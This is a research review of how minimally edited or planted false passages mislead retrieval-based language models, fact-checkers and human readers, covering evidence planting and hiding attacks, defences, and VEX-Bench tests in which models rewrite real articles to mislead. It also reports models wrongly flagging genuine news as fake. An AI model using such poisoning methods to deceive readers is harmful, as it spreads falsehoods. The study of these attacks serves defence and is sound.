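For most small facts in local news, a model has nothing to compare the passage with. It could still decline to answer, and Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, examined whether three small models do. The models had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer. Without any passages, they answered only 12% of the questions correctly.

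Setiawan took a Wikipedia passage containing the answer to a question, replaced the answer with another of the same type and placed the passage among four others that did not contain it. In one edited passage, the singer Tami Lynn became Anne Archer, while her birth year and birthplace stayed the same. The models had instructions to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information.

When no passage contained an answer, the models followed the instruction almost perfectly and answered at most 1% of the questions. When one passage contained a false answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name or number. Asking the models to reason step by step first only reduced the answer rate to 37.8%. The instruction concerns only whether there is enough information, and an altered passage contains enough, even though the information is false.

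Setiawan then added a check that compared the model's answer with the one it gave without any passages, and made it abstain if the two disagreed. The answer rate on altered passages fell to 13.3%. But the rate on genuine passages also fell, from 79.3% to 33.4%, because the check threw away many correct answers that the small model could not have given from memory.

Averaged over all the instructions and checks, the models abstained on 82% of altered questions that required combining facts from two passages, compared with 52% of those for which one passage was usually enough. Setiawan suggests that swapping a name can break the connection between the two facts, which lets the model detect an inconsistency. If so, an edit is harder to detect when nothing else depends on the changed detail, as with the opening year of the Harrow Street bridge.

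### Comparing one source with another

Other documents can expose a false passage if the system reads them. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built an artificial internet of 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events, then placed one false article at the top of the first search results. The models could search and read without limit, and several other articles contradicted the false one, but GPT-5's accuracy still fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. It used the search and reading tools 6.61 times per question, barely more than its usual 6.45.

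People using the same search tool dropped only from 98% to 93%, although the sample was small. The false article was a fabrication, and GPT-5 is older than the models in Luo and colleagues' test. But the experiment shows that access to accurate sources isn't enough if a system settles for the first plausible one.

*MIRAGE*, by Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), came closer to the 2023 experiment and automated the comparison of sources. They used GPT-4o-mini to alter real passages by changing a single fact, reversing a claim, slanting the framing or inventing details. They call these edits minimal, but they told the model to keep only 50% to 80% of a passage's words and word fragments, while the bridge edit kept more than 98% of the words. Language models then wrote long answers to questions using 20 passages each, and an automatic checker split the answers into claims and scored their accuracy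 from 0 to 100.

With unaltered passages, GPT-5-mini scored 82.69. Its score fell to 54.40 when half of the passages were altered and to 37.69 when all were. Without any passages it scored 70.33, so it did better from memory than with either set of altered passages. The same was true of the other four models. With GPT-4o-mini, none of the ten earlier defences that Eletter and colleagues tried did better than answering from memory. The share of false passages was much higher than in 2023, when each question had one false document among millions of real passages.

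Their own defence splits the retrieved passages into sentences and uses a separate model to judge which ones support or contradict each other. It also searches for evidence against the most prominent claims, then removes sentences that conflict with the rest. If too many contradictions remain, or too few independent websites support what is left, the system ignores the passages and answers from memory.

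With this defence, GPT-5-mini scored 80.52 when half the passages were altered and 73.70 when all were. Part of that recovery came from answering from memory instead of using the passages. Across the four sets of questions, the system relied on the passages for 87% of questions when they were genuine, 49% when half were altered and none when all were. Memory works for well-known subjects, but it would help little with a question about last week's council meeting.

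The defence also benefits from how the researchers produced the false passages. GPT-4o-mini altered each one separately, so the errors tended to contradict each other as well as the genuine text. If a deceiver inserted the same false claim into ten source articles, the articles would agree on it. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that their system could rate coordinated misinformation as trustworthy and can miss paraphrases and omissions.

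## People and language models judging altered news without the original

Someone who reads an altered article usually hasn't seen the original and rarely looks for another report of the same event. They judge the article by the writing, what they already know, and whether the details fit together. A language model without a search tool is in the same position, although it was trained on far more text than a person reads.

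### Ten readers and 650 false stories

Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, tested people and models on false news that GPT-3.5 had produced in seven ways. In one of these, GPT-3.5 took 145 true items from a collection based on the fact-checking site PolitiFact and turned each into six false ones, with a different kind of error in each: unsubstantiated content, total fabrication, outdated information, ambiguous description, incomplete facts or false context. The changes did not have to be small, and a total fabrication alters much more than one word.

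Ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each read 650 items and labelled them factual or nonfactual by impression alone. They recognised 34.3% of the manipulated items as false, compared with 40.7% of the false news written by people. With so few judges, the difference could be due to chance, and two of the ten did better on the manipulated items.

Their worst result, 9.6%, was on stories that GPT-3.5 wrote in response to a bare request for news. The model had no news to report, so it made up dates, names, addresses, numbers and quotations, the same kinds of detail that a minimal-edit revision changes. If readers overlook invented details throughout a story, they will probably also overlook one wrong year in a real article. An injected claim might attract more attention, though, because it may be surprising and, unlike GPT-3.5's inventions, it is planted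 for a purpose.

The judges also seem to have relied on tone. When GPT-3.5 rewrote human-written falsehoods in a calmer style but kept their content, recognition fell to 24.2%. *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content*, a study of news in Portuguese, suggests that the formal, positive tone of model-written falsehoods may make them more credible. An article altered by small edits keeps the tone of a professional reporter without a model's help.

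All 650 items were false, so the test cannot distinguish a skilled judge from one who tends to answer "nonfactual". Someone who called a random third of the items false would have scored about 33% on the manipulated ones, almost the same as the group's score. One judge had the highest score both on those items (49%) and on human-written falsehoods (56%), which could reflect either skill or that tendency. People did better in the negation study, where the researchers had highlighted the places to look.

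*Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (2025) describes a later experiment that included genuine news. In it, 110 people used language models to create 252 fake stories, and 84 annotators took part in the detection tests. People and models were both about 60% accurate on the fake stories, but the models were about 68% more effective on real news than people, who wrongly distrusted many more true stories.

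### What readers notice when a model rewrites an article

In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) gave 225 people in the United States an article about emergency managers who no longer counted on federal disaster aid. Forty-five people read the original. The others each read one of four versions in which a language model had made the tone neutral or emotional and the framing balanced or one-sided. These readers did not know that anything had changed.

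Readers trusted the altered versions about as much as the original. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 5.38 for the original and between 5.20 and 5.44 for the altered versions. But the emotional versions upset readers more. On a five-point scale, disgust rose from 2.62 for the original to 3.36 for one of them, and anxiety rose from 2.84 to 3.53 for the other.

Readers also rated the one-sided versions no more one-sided than the balanced ones. Perhaps people can't judge what an article leaves out unless they have something to compare it with. The questions may also have been insensitive, because average ratings were close to 5 on almost every question, including those about trust and bias. With 45 readers per version, the study would probably have missed differences of less than half a point.

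The researchers then revealed that a language model had changed the text and showed participants the original. Trust fell by about a quarter of a point. (The paper's abstract reports a modest improvement instead, which its own results contradict.)

This study cannot show how many people would notice a false date, because it planted no false facts and did not ask readers to look for errors. Three expert coders gave the rewritten versions 6.75 out of 7 for keeping the original's content. Still, readers' ratings of trust and bias barely changed even though the edits ran through the whole article, and one altered number gives a reader much less to notice.

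### Newer models catch more, but miss mixtures

The models of 2023 were no better than people at detecting invented details. GPT-3.5 detected none of the false stories it had generated for Chen and Shu, and GPT-4 detected 10%. But GPT-4 detected 48.6% of human-written political falsehoods, or 62.6% when it reasoned step by step.

In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on 6,798 false articles. Language models wrote the articles in six ways, starting from claims investigated by the fact-checking site Snopes, and then polished them. Some were entirely false and others mixed true and false material. The table gives the share that three of the models recognised as fake, averaged over two methods of polishing. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, both from late 2025, ran at medium reasoning settings.

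| Kind of article | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story built around a false claim | 29% | 88% | 95% |
| Story invented from a topic | 11% | 66% | 91% |
| False story imitating a real article | 13% | 62% | 76% |
| True claim with invented background | 1% | 51% | 74% |
| True claim with background from another story | 2% | 45% | 65% |
| True claim with small factual changes | 2% | 49% | 63% |

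Newer models are much better at detecting altered news without the original. GPT-4o caught about one in 70 of the articles with small factual changes, while Gemini 3 Flash caught almost two in three. But the articles most like a minimal-edit revision were among the hardest for every model in the table, and GPT-5.1 missed about half of them.

More reasoning did not always help. Gemini 3 Flash improved on all six kinds of article when it moved from minimal to medium reasoning. GPT-5.1 improved on three and got worse on the other three, including articles that combined true claims with background from another story.

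Gemini was worse at detecting articles with extra true statements than articles with invented citations or quotations from authorities. Wang and colleagues suggest that the invented material gives a detector more errors to find. A minimally edited article would contain very few errors.

The test is probably easier than judging a real minimal-edit revision, for two reasons. First, a model wrote every article in full, including those with small factual changes, so a detector could pick up signs of machine writing. Second, Snopes covers widely shared rumours, which may appear in the models' training data. GPT-5.1 did comparatively poorly on local news, which training data covers less.

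### How often models distrust genuine news

Every article in that test was fake, so a model could have scored 100% by calling everything fake. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) measured how often models mistake real news for fake, giving four models 1,800 genuine articles and no search tools. GPT-5.2 called 12.1% of the hard news and 20.9% of the entertainment news fake. The figures for DeepSeek V3.2 were 7.4% and 17.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made very few such mistakes.

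A tendency to call articles fake is therefore unlikely to fully explain Gemini's good results on fake articles. It might explain some of GPT-5.1's good results if that model resembles GPT-5.2, but the two studies used different articles and instructions.

Lai also tested DeepSeek on 347 fake entertainment articles, and it recognised 51.3% of them. At these rates, only about one flag in 35 would be correct on an entertainment site where one article in a hundred is fake. When Lai gave DeepSeek the same instruction again for the 249 entertainment articles it had wrongly flagged, it changed its answer on 94 of them.

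Writing style did not explain the mistakes well. Lai had 50 entertainment articles rewritten to sound like hard news, and GPT-5.2 then called 32% of them fake, up from 22%. The models' explanations were more informative. In 41% of the 85 mistaken verdicts Lai examined, the model had treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify. An unverifiable claim is a reason to be unsure, but the models had to answer "real" or "fake".

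### Finding one wrong word in a newspaper

*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) came closest to testing one-word edits. The researchers, who worked at the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei, began with 234 published corrections, 200 of which concerned a wrong word or number. They then used software to make similar errors in 1,100 texts from Nikkei articles by swapping a name, number, date, unit or other word. The software replaced every occurrence of the word so that the text would not contradict itself. They left another 100 texts unchanged.

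GPT-5.4 had to mark the altered words without searching for evidence. It found 38.8% of them, and 78.7% of the words it marked had in fact been altered. That precision would be far lower in an ordinary newspaper, because 11 out of 12 texts in this test had an altered word.

The researchers also sorted the errors by what a reader would need to notice them. GPT-5.4 did best when the surrounding text was enough to reveal the error. It did much worse when noticing the error required outside knowledge, as it did for most errors. Wrong units and wrong numbers of zeros were an exception, because they often produce absurd results that a reader can doubt without knowing the correct figure, such as a weight of 635 grams for the heaviest person on record.

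GPT-5.4 did much worse on 147 errors that Nikkei had printed and later corrected, with an F1 of 16.9% for finding the wrong words, compared with 52.0% for the artificial errors. Iwamoto and colleagues attribute the gap to background knowledge that the articles left unstated and to the errors being more complex. Selection probably contributed too, because reporters and editors had read the articles before publication and presumably removed the obvious mistakes. A deceiver who rereads their edits and discards the clumsy ones would similarly leave errors that are harder to spot.

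Short edits can also be harder to detect than long ones. *Decoupling Consistency and Conflict across MLLM Layers for Fake News Detection* (2026) presents a detector for news that combines text and images. It caught 35.8% of altered items in which the changed passage made up at most 5% of the text, compared with 52.1% in the group with the longest changes. The one-word bridge edit would fall well within the 5% limit.

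### False claims that arrive with support

An injected claim also gains support from the article around it. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a related situation, false claims presented with fabricated evidence. They had GPT-4.1 write three false claims from each of 1,600 news articles. The hardest claims stayed close to the article but shifted its logic or left out important context.

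GPT-4.1 also wrote three short comments for each claim that implied it was true. It then criticised and revised them over several rounds to remove conflicts with well-known facts. The models under test rated how much they believed each claim, from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the hardest claims:

| Model | Claim alone | With first drafts of comments | With comments after three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
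| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| Qwen-Turbo without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |
| Qwen-Turbo with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |

The first drafts lowered GPT-5's belief in the claims, but the revisions raised it almost to the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. Qwen-Turbo was easier to persuade when it reasoned. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models look for a coherent account of whatever material they receive, and the fabricated comments were coherent.

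They also conclude that larger models can be more vulnerable, since Qwen2.5-72B ended with a higher average belief than the smaller Qwen2.5-32B. Their figures support this less well. On the hardest claims, the larger model started with a higher belief, but the evidence raised it less. Its belief rose by 1.29 points from 2.56, while the smaller model's rose by 1.79 from 1.90.

The instructions may explain part of the effect. They told the models to judge each claim by the evidence provided, and a model that follows this instruction should rate a claim higher when the evidence looks good. The experiment also included no true claims, so it does not show whether the models would still have rated true claims higher than false ones.

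In the proposed defence, a second model describes the intention behind each comment before the first model reads it. When GPT-4.1 wrote these descriptions, GPT-5's average belief in the hardest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. The descriptions might also make a model doubt honest evidence, but the researchers did not test this.

The experiment used short claims with invented comments, not edited articles. In an edited article, the text around an injected claim is real, so a model that checks it against memory would find most of it correct. But that text rarely supports the altered detail. The true sentences about the bridge's stone and its daily traffic make the passage look reliable, though they give no reason to believe that the bridge opened in 1951. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that true surrounding text raises belief in an injected claim, but it doesn't show by how much.

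### Events after a model's training

Better models can help detect errors that contradict the rest of the text or facts they learned in training, but training gives them no knowledge of later events.

Most of these experiments are weak evidence about that last case because they use old news. The Nikkei texts with artificial errors date from December 2020, and Lai's articles come from a collection described in a 2020 paper. Models from 2026 could have been trained on reports of the same events, so they might score lower on this morning's news.

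*LiveFact* (2026), a newer benchmark, is designed to separate a model's use of evidence from its memory. For each news event, it lets the model read only material dated up to a cut-off, such as three days before the event, the day of the headline or three days after. It also measures how far the model relies on what it has memorised about the people and organisations in the story.

There is a limit here that no amount of capability removes. Suppose a town council votes 7 to 5 for a new budget after a model's training has ended, and someone changes the score to 8 to 4. The model can only ask how plausible each score is. Let p(x) be the probability that a genuine report of this kind contains the detail x, and q(x) the probability that an altered report does. The best possible suspicion score is the ratio

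q(x) ÷ p(x)

If false details follow the same pattern as true ones, p and q are equal, so the ratio is always 1. The AUROC is then 50% for any detector, because the text contains no information about which version is true.

Real deceivers usually leave some clue in the text, because they want readers to believe something that matters. A report that the council had voted 12 to 0 to sell the town hall would stand out. But newspapers also print things because they are surprising. Suppose 30% of altered articles contain a surprising detail, and so do 10% of genuine ones. A detector that flagged every surprise would catch 30% of the altered articles, with an AUROC of only 60%. To do much better, the model would have to look up another account of the vote.

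## Altering the evidence that fact-checkers read

Looking up another account only helps if that account is accurate. An altered article can enter a fact verification system's evidence repository and serve as evidence for the false claim inserted into it. FEVER and similar test sets leave out this risk because they treat everything in the repository as true.

Du and colleagues give two reasons to expect false evidence. To check a claim about a new event, a system must rely on reports from the same few days, and some of those may repeat the falsehood. Established reference works can also be wrong for a long time. The Croatian Wikipedia had a pro-nationalist bias for at least ten years, and an altered Russian copy of Wikipedia is now in use.

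### One false sentence in a Wikipedia article

Du and colleagues tested three fact verification systems, CorefBERT, KGAT and MLA, on claims from FEVER. They used a model to paraphrase each claim, then appended the paraphrase to Wikipedia articles relevant to the claim. For the claim that Damon Albarn's debut album came out in 2011, one added sentence was "Albarn's first album was released in 2011." They left the rest of each article unchanged, including any sentence that contradicted the claim.

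Wikipedia refuted half of the claims and had too little evidence to settle the other half. For comparison, the researchers added crude versions of the claims, made by swapping names, numbers or other words. One dated the debut album of "Stefan Blur" to 1822. The table shows the percentage of claims that each system labelled correctly.

| System | Claims | Unaltered articles | Crude word replacement | Paraphrased claim |
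|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | All | 73.05 | 53.83 | 32.62 |
| CorefBERT | Refuted | 74.03 | 66.50 | 36.66 |
| CorefBERT | Not enough evidence | 72.07 | 41.15 | 28.58 |
| KGAT | All | 70.76 | 42.82 | 37.22 |
| KGAT | Refuted | 72.50 | 68.90 | 51.74 |
| KGAT | Not enough evidence | 69.01 | 16.74 | 22.70 |
| MLA | All | 75.92 | 60.93 | 52.72 |
| MLA | Refuted | 78.71 | 81.83 | 70.57 |
| MLA | Not enough evidence | 73.13 | 40.02 | 34.86 |

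Paraphrases did more damage than crude replacements overall, except to KGAT on claims without enough evidence. This suggests the systems were not just reacting to an extra sentence on the same subject. A sentence with a wrong date contradicts the claim, so it may have led KGAT to wrongly answer "refuted" when the evidence was insufficient. This would also explain why MLA got slightly better at claims that Wikipedia refutes, since "refuted" is the right answer there.

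With paraphrases, all three systems lost the most accuracy on claims without enough evidence. CorefBERT lost 43 points on these and 37 on refuted claims, while MLA lost 38 and 8. For a refuted claim, the system usually also finds a true sentence that contradicts the planted one, but for a claim without enough evidence, it has no such sentence to find. Du and colleagues compare this to a "data void", a topic on which a search finds little or nothing reliable. They also suggest that the language models inside these systems had learned some of the relevant facts in training, which made the systems less likely to accept refuted claims.

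The losses on claims without enough evidence occur partly because the systems work as designed. When the only relevant sentence in the repository supports a claim, they are meant to answer "supported". Some of these claims may even be true, since Wikipedia neither confirms nor refutes them. Better reasoning about that sentence would not help much, but knowing where it came from might.

The attacker in this study knew the exact claim that the system would check, whereas a real deceiver would usually have to guess it. Du and colleagues raise this problem for a companion attack, in which Grover wrote whole false documents, but it also applies to the added sentences, which started from the claim too. The companion attack shows how much targeting can matter. Grover's documents reduced KGAT's accuracy from 70.76% to 29.02%, while a collection of 74 million real news articles that shared keywords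 with the claims reduced it only to 67.10%. However, most of those articles were probably not written to support the claims.

The researchers also had to assume that the systems would retrieve Grover's documents. The main tests left out true claims because it was hard to produce evidence against them. In a separate test, the researchers wrote false counterclaims by hand for 100 true claims and had Grover write documents from them. Accuracy rose from 92% to 93%, and Grover sometimes affirmed the original claim instead of contradicting it.

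### Hiding evidence and planting it

An attacker can also damage a fact-checking system without adding anything false. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) distinguishes "camouflaging", which hides the evidence needed to check a claim, from "planting", which supplies misleading evidence.

In the invented bridge passage, changing 1931 to 1951 makes the date false. Deleting "in 1931" leaves a true sentence about a bridge that opened after two winters of flooding, but a system can no longer use it to confirm the year.

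In one test of hiding evidence, a model paraphrased the relevant Wikipedia sentences, and the researchers chose versions that tended to leave out the detail the claim depended on. With these versions as evidence, the fact-checking model KGAT's accuracy on true claims fell from 89.0% to 51.0%. When its answer changed, the new answer was usually "not enough information". A system that checks whether statements are true would have difficulty catching this kind of edit, because each remaining statement can be true.

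In a test of planting, a model rewrote relevant sentences to agree with false claims. This lowered the fact-checker KGAT's accuracy on claims that Wikipedia refuted from 71.2% to 38.4%. The rewriting model could replace up to 13 words or word fragments per sentence, so its edits were larger than a changed date but kept part of the original context.

Abdelnabi and Fritz also tested both attacks with the altered evidence added beside the original instead of replacing it. Hiding evidence no longer worked, since accuracy on true claims was 88.8%, almost the same as without an attack. Planting evidence still worked. With a simpler version of the rewriting, accuracy on false claims was 51.2% when both versions were present, compared with 49.2% when the false evidence replaced the true evidence. Keeping an accurate copy in the repository therefore protects against hidden evidence much better than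 against planted evidence.

Planting still worked about as well when the researchers reworded the claims after altering the evidence. This partly answers the objection that an attacker would not know the exact claim, though the attacker still had to know what it was about.

Making the systems reject true claims was harder. For the true claim that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*, the system retrieved three planted sentences that named Columbia Pictures instead. It still labelled the claim as supported, and its confidence fell only from 0.96 to 0.86. Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that the model accepted a claim if any retrieved sentence agreed with it and ignored the others, which would also explain why a single planted sentence could make it accept a false claim. FEVER had given the model few examples of contradictory evidence to learn from.

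### How newer systems cope

These systems are old, but current language models have similar problems. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, tested GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 638 claims about subjects such as politics, medicine and history. Each model read three documents per claim and labelled the claim true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or uncertain. The researchers replaced one, two or all three documents with false evidence. One type of false evidence was real documents with altered names, numbers, dates or causal relationships.

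When GPT-5.4 judged the evidence directly, its accuracy was 50.2% with three genuine documents, 38.7% with one altered document, 33.2% with two and 18.2% with three. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 52.7% to 39.2%, 30.4% and 8.8%. Averaged over both models, four checking methods and all levels of contamination, accuracy was lowest with edited documents, at 19.4%. With the other types of false evidence, which included fabrications and documents containing instructions to the model, it was between 24.3% and 29.6%.

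In the 2023 question-answering experiment, by contrast, revised passages seemed to do less harm than fabrications once a system had read them. The difference may be that the edits in *GPE* targeted facts that decided the verdict. The newer systems also read only three documents, so each one mattered more. But when all three documents were false, GPT-5.4 did better with edited ones than with one type of fabrication, which reduced its direct accuracy to 4.2%.

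Some of the largest losses look worse than they are because the test requires an exact label. When GPT-5.4 constructed arguments for and against each claim before deciding, a single altered document reduced its accuracy from 51.7% to 9.2%. Its score with partial credit for nearby labels fell less, from 82.5 to 61.4 out of 100. If two documents support a claim and one contradicts it, "half true" is a reasonable answer, but the test counts it as wrong.

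Splitting a claim into smaller statements does not solve the problem, because the system still checks each statement against the same altered documents. With GPT-5.4, the score of a method that checked individual facts fell from 49.2% to 16.8% when one document was altered. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that planted evidence could mislead systems that split claims into parts.

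It is less clear how easily someone could do this outside a laboratory. In *GPE*, the researchers gave the altered documents directly to the systems. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) argues that attacks on evidence often require strong control over sources, which is hard to get when a system searches the live web. This objection applies more to hiding evidence, where an attacker would have to change every accessible copy, than to planting it, where the evidence only has to appear somewhere the system will look.

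Filters that remove suspicious evidence have had mixed results. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) tested them on fluent false sentences written by a language model. An earlier filter, reported to detect 94% of other attacks, caught only 27% to 38% of these sentences. The paper's own filter caught 70% to 86%, but it always discards ten of the 20 sentences retrieved for a claim, and discarding ten at random would catch about 50%.

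The study also contaminated only the evidence used to train the fact-checking model, not the evidence the model read during the test. The filter looks for sentences that differ from the others in meaning or vocabulary, so it would probably have trouble detecting a genuine sentence in which only a year had been changed.

### When copies look like confirmation

Abdelnabi and Fritz recommend checking diverse and independent sources, as journalists do. However, several reports are independent evidence only if they don't all come from the same original source.

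Suppose a report is right 65% of the time and a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. Each independent report supporting the claim multiplies the odds by 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.86. One report raises the probability to 65%, and three independent reports raise it to 86%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability should stay at 65%.

An earlier paper, *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), found that 13 language models generally preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference.

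Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, first searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies and linked 18.9% of the articles to one from another outlet. The real share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and would have missed many copies. Most of the links they examined came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or syndicated content. Some were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages, but removing that text hardly changed the overall share.

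The researchers then asked four language models to judge claims about invented people, such as where someone was born. Because the people were invented, the models had to rely on the reports they were given. The table shows the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Judge | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
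|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

Llama and phi4, the two smaller models, treated copies as confirmation even when a note explained that all three came from the same wire story. The effect on Llama depended on the copies appearing under different outlets' names, since it accepted none of the claims when all three came from a single outlet. The effect persisted when the models could answer "unsure". With that option, phi4 accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies.

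Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after one report, so copies could hardly raise the number it accepted. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected. It accepted 64% of the claims after one report with no note, but none after three copies with the note. It also rejected the true claims about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as information about the number of sources.

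More recent models can do this calculation well when given enough information. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six abstract reports from two sources and told them how reliable and how closely related the reports were. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always gave the correct probability and did not treat copies or rewordings as new evidence. But Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three reports from one source nearly three times the correct weight when the second and third added no new information.

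Telling the models to count each source only once helped Haiku in that case. But it made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports contained separate errors and so did add evidence. The experiment also supplied precise figures for reliability and dependence, which news articles don't contain, so a system that checks news would first have to work out which reports came from the same source.

### Grouping reports by origin

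Metales and colleagues tried to do this automatically. Their program used two tests to group reports that appeared to be copies into chains, then showed the judge only the earliest report in each chain. The first test looked for long stretches of matching text, and it found reprints but none of the copies that a language model had reworded. The second measured how many of the names, dates, numbers and quotations in a report were missing from an earlier, similar one. Rewording usually keeps these details, while an independent reporter tends to add new ones.

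To test the program, the researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles. Some false claims appeared in an article and its real reprints by at least ten other outlets. Others appeared in ten rewordings of an article by phi4, with or without invented details. In a fourth condition, two independently written articles contained the same false claim, as if two sources had agreed to lie. The judge decided which claims a language model would learn from the news. The table shows the percentage of claims that each judge accepted.

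| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, in reprints | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| False, in reworded copies | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| False, in reworded copies with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| False, from two cooperating sources | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |
| True | 51 | 49 | 34 | 24 |

Without grouping, both judges accepted a larger share of the copied lies than of the true claims, probably because the lies appeared in more reports. Grouping removed most of the lies' advantage. It could not counter the cooperating sources, because they had not copied each other.

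With grouping, phi4 accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims. Llama accepted about 10 points fewer, which was roughly three in ten of the true claims it had previously accepted. Llama relied heavily on repetition, and grouping removed the copies that had led it to accept true claims. Even without grouping, phi4 rejected about half of the true claims, so neither judge would make a good fact-checker.

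A rule that accepted any claim found in two chains needed no judge. However, it accepted only half of the true claims, because the researchers had assumed that the other half came from a single source, and it accepted 99% of the lies from cooperating sources.

Missed copies can undermine such a rule, because each one looks like a second source. If the program recognises each copy with a probability of 92% and its errors are independent, the chance of missing at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. An attacker could then benefit from publishing more copies. In practice the errors were not independent. The program missed at least one copy in 15% of 20 sets of reworded articles, compared with the 46% expected from independent errors. Most of its mistakes were in a few hard-to-recognise sets.

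The results for reprints are probably too good, because the researchers had found those reprints with the same text-matching method, which was almost certain to recognise them again. This problem does not affect the reworded copies. But the program recognised only 17% of a separate group of articles that journalists had written in their own words from the same source. Those journalists often added names and figures, which made their articles look independent.

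Metales and colleagues call the claims "controlled" because they wrote and inserted them instead of finding them in the news. Every report therefore contained the same names from the claim, which made copies and independent reports look more alike. The judge also read only the outlet's name and the sentence containing the claim. In a real article, it would have to handle several claims, along with qualifications and background. The researchers have not yet tested the program on claims that spread naturally.

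They also did not test what happens when two versions of an article disagree. A minimal-edit revision would share nearly all its words with the source article, so the program would probably put both in the same chain and show the judge only the earlier one. If that was the source article, the judge would never see the false version. But if a newspaper printed a wrong figure and later corrected it, the program would discard the correction as a copy.

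## Current models rewriting real articles, and what checking costs

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang and colleagues gave seven newer models a task similar to the one GPT-3.5 was given in the 2023 revision study. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Flash. The researchers also estimated how trustworthy the rewritten articles would look to someone deciding what to fact-check, and how much a check would cost.

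### Two tasks and 60 topics

The topics came from news published between January 2025 and March 2026, with ten each in health, politics, public safety, finance, identity groups and the environment. Each was a neutral label, such as "measles resurgence". In the fabrication task, the model wrote an article from the label alone. In the rewriting task, it received a real article on the topic and had to make it misleading.

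The researchers made each request in seven ways, most of them taken from earlier studies. Across seven models, 60 topics and two tasks, that made 5,880 attempts. They refer to all 5,880 as articles, but about a third failed or counted as refusals, which leaves roughly 3,900 usable texts.

One of the prompts came from the 2023 revision study. When rewriting an article, the model had to falsify one key fact and keep everything else accurate, so these texts are the closest in the test to minimal-edit revisions. But the model also had to keep the article between 200 and 400 words and supply a headline, a source, a contact and a date, none of which is involved in changing one number in a real article.

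In the matching fabrication task, models were asked only for an informative article, as in 2023, so any falsehoods were accidental. This makes it hard to compare with the rewriting task, where the falsehood was deliberate. A second method helps because models were also asked to change one fact in the rewrites, but their fabrications were meant to be false.

### Scores for a quick look

Fact-checkers can't check everything, so they first screen articles to decide which ones deserve their time. GPT-5.2 imitated this step. It read each article without looking anything up and gave it five scores from 1 to 5:

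- checkability: how many specific claims it makes that evidence could disprove
- harm: what could happen if people believed it
- source credibility: how much institutional authority it invokes
- journalistic appearance: how well it imitates real journalism
- expected checking cost: how much work a check would probably take

The paper converts these to percentages, with 1 becoming 0% and 5 becoming 100%.

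A separate fact-checking agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, then split each article into 10 to 20 claims, looked for evidence for them, and reported the share it could support. It also reported how many of the named people, institutions, publications and contact details were real.

| Measure (%) | Revision method, fabricated | Revision method, rewritten | Second method, fabricated | Second method, rewritten |
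|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkability | 96.1 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 94.6 |
| Harm | 44.2 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 48.3 |
| Source credibility | 79.2 | 88.5 | 79.7 | 91.4 |
| Journalistic appearance | 72.4 | 79.6 | 72.9 | 80.4 |
| Expected checking cost | 48.1 | 40.3 | 52.3 | 38.8 |
| Claims supported | 53.1 | 76.2 | 9.5 | 82.7 |
| Named entities real | 47.5 | 65.8 | 45.0 | 70.1 |

### Credibility from the source article

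With both methods, rewrites looked more credible and more like journalism than fabrications did, but GPT-5.2 expected them to take less work to check. The revision method's rewrites averaged about 2.6 on the original scale for checking effort, where 2 means a few public sources would be enough and 3 means hours of research or specialist reading.

This is probably because a rewrite keeps the source article's institutions, reports and quotations, which also give a checker possible places to look. When Huang and colleagues compared group averages across models and methods, source credibility rose with the share of real entities but was largely unrelated to the share of supported claims.

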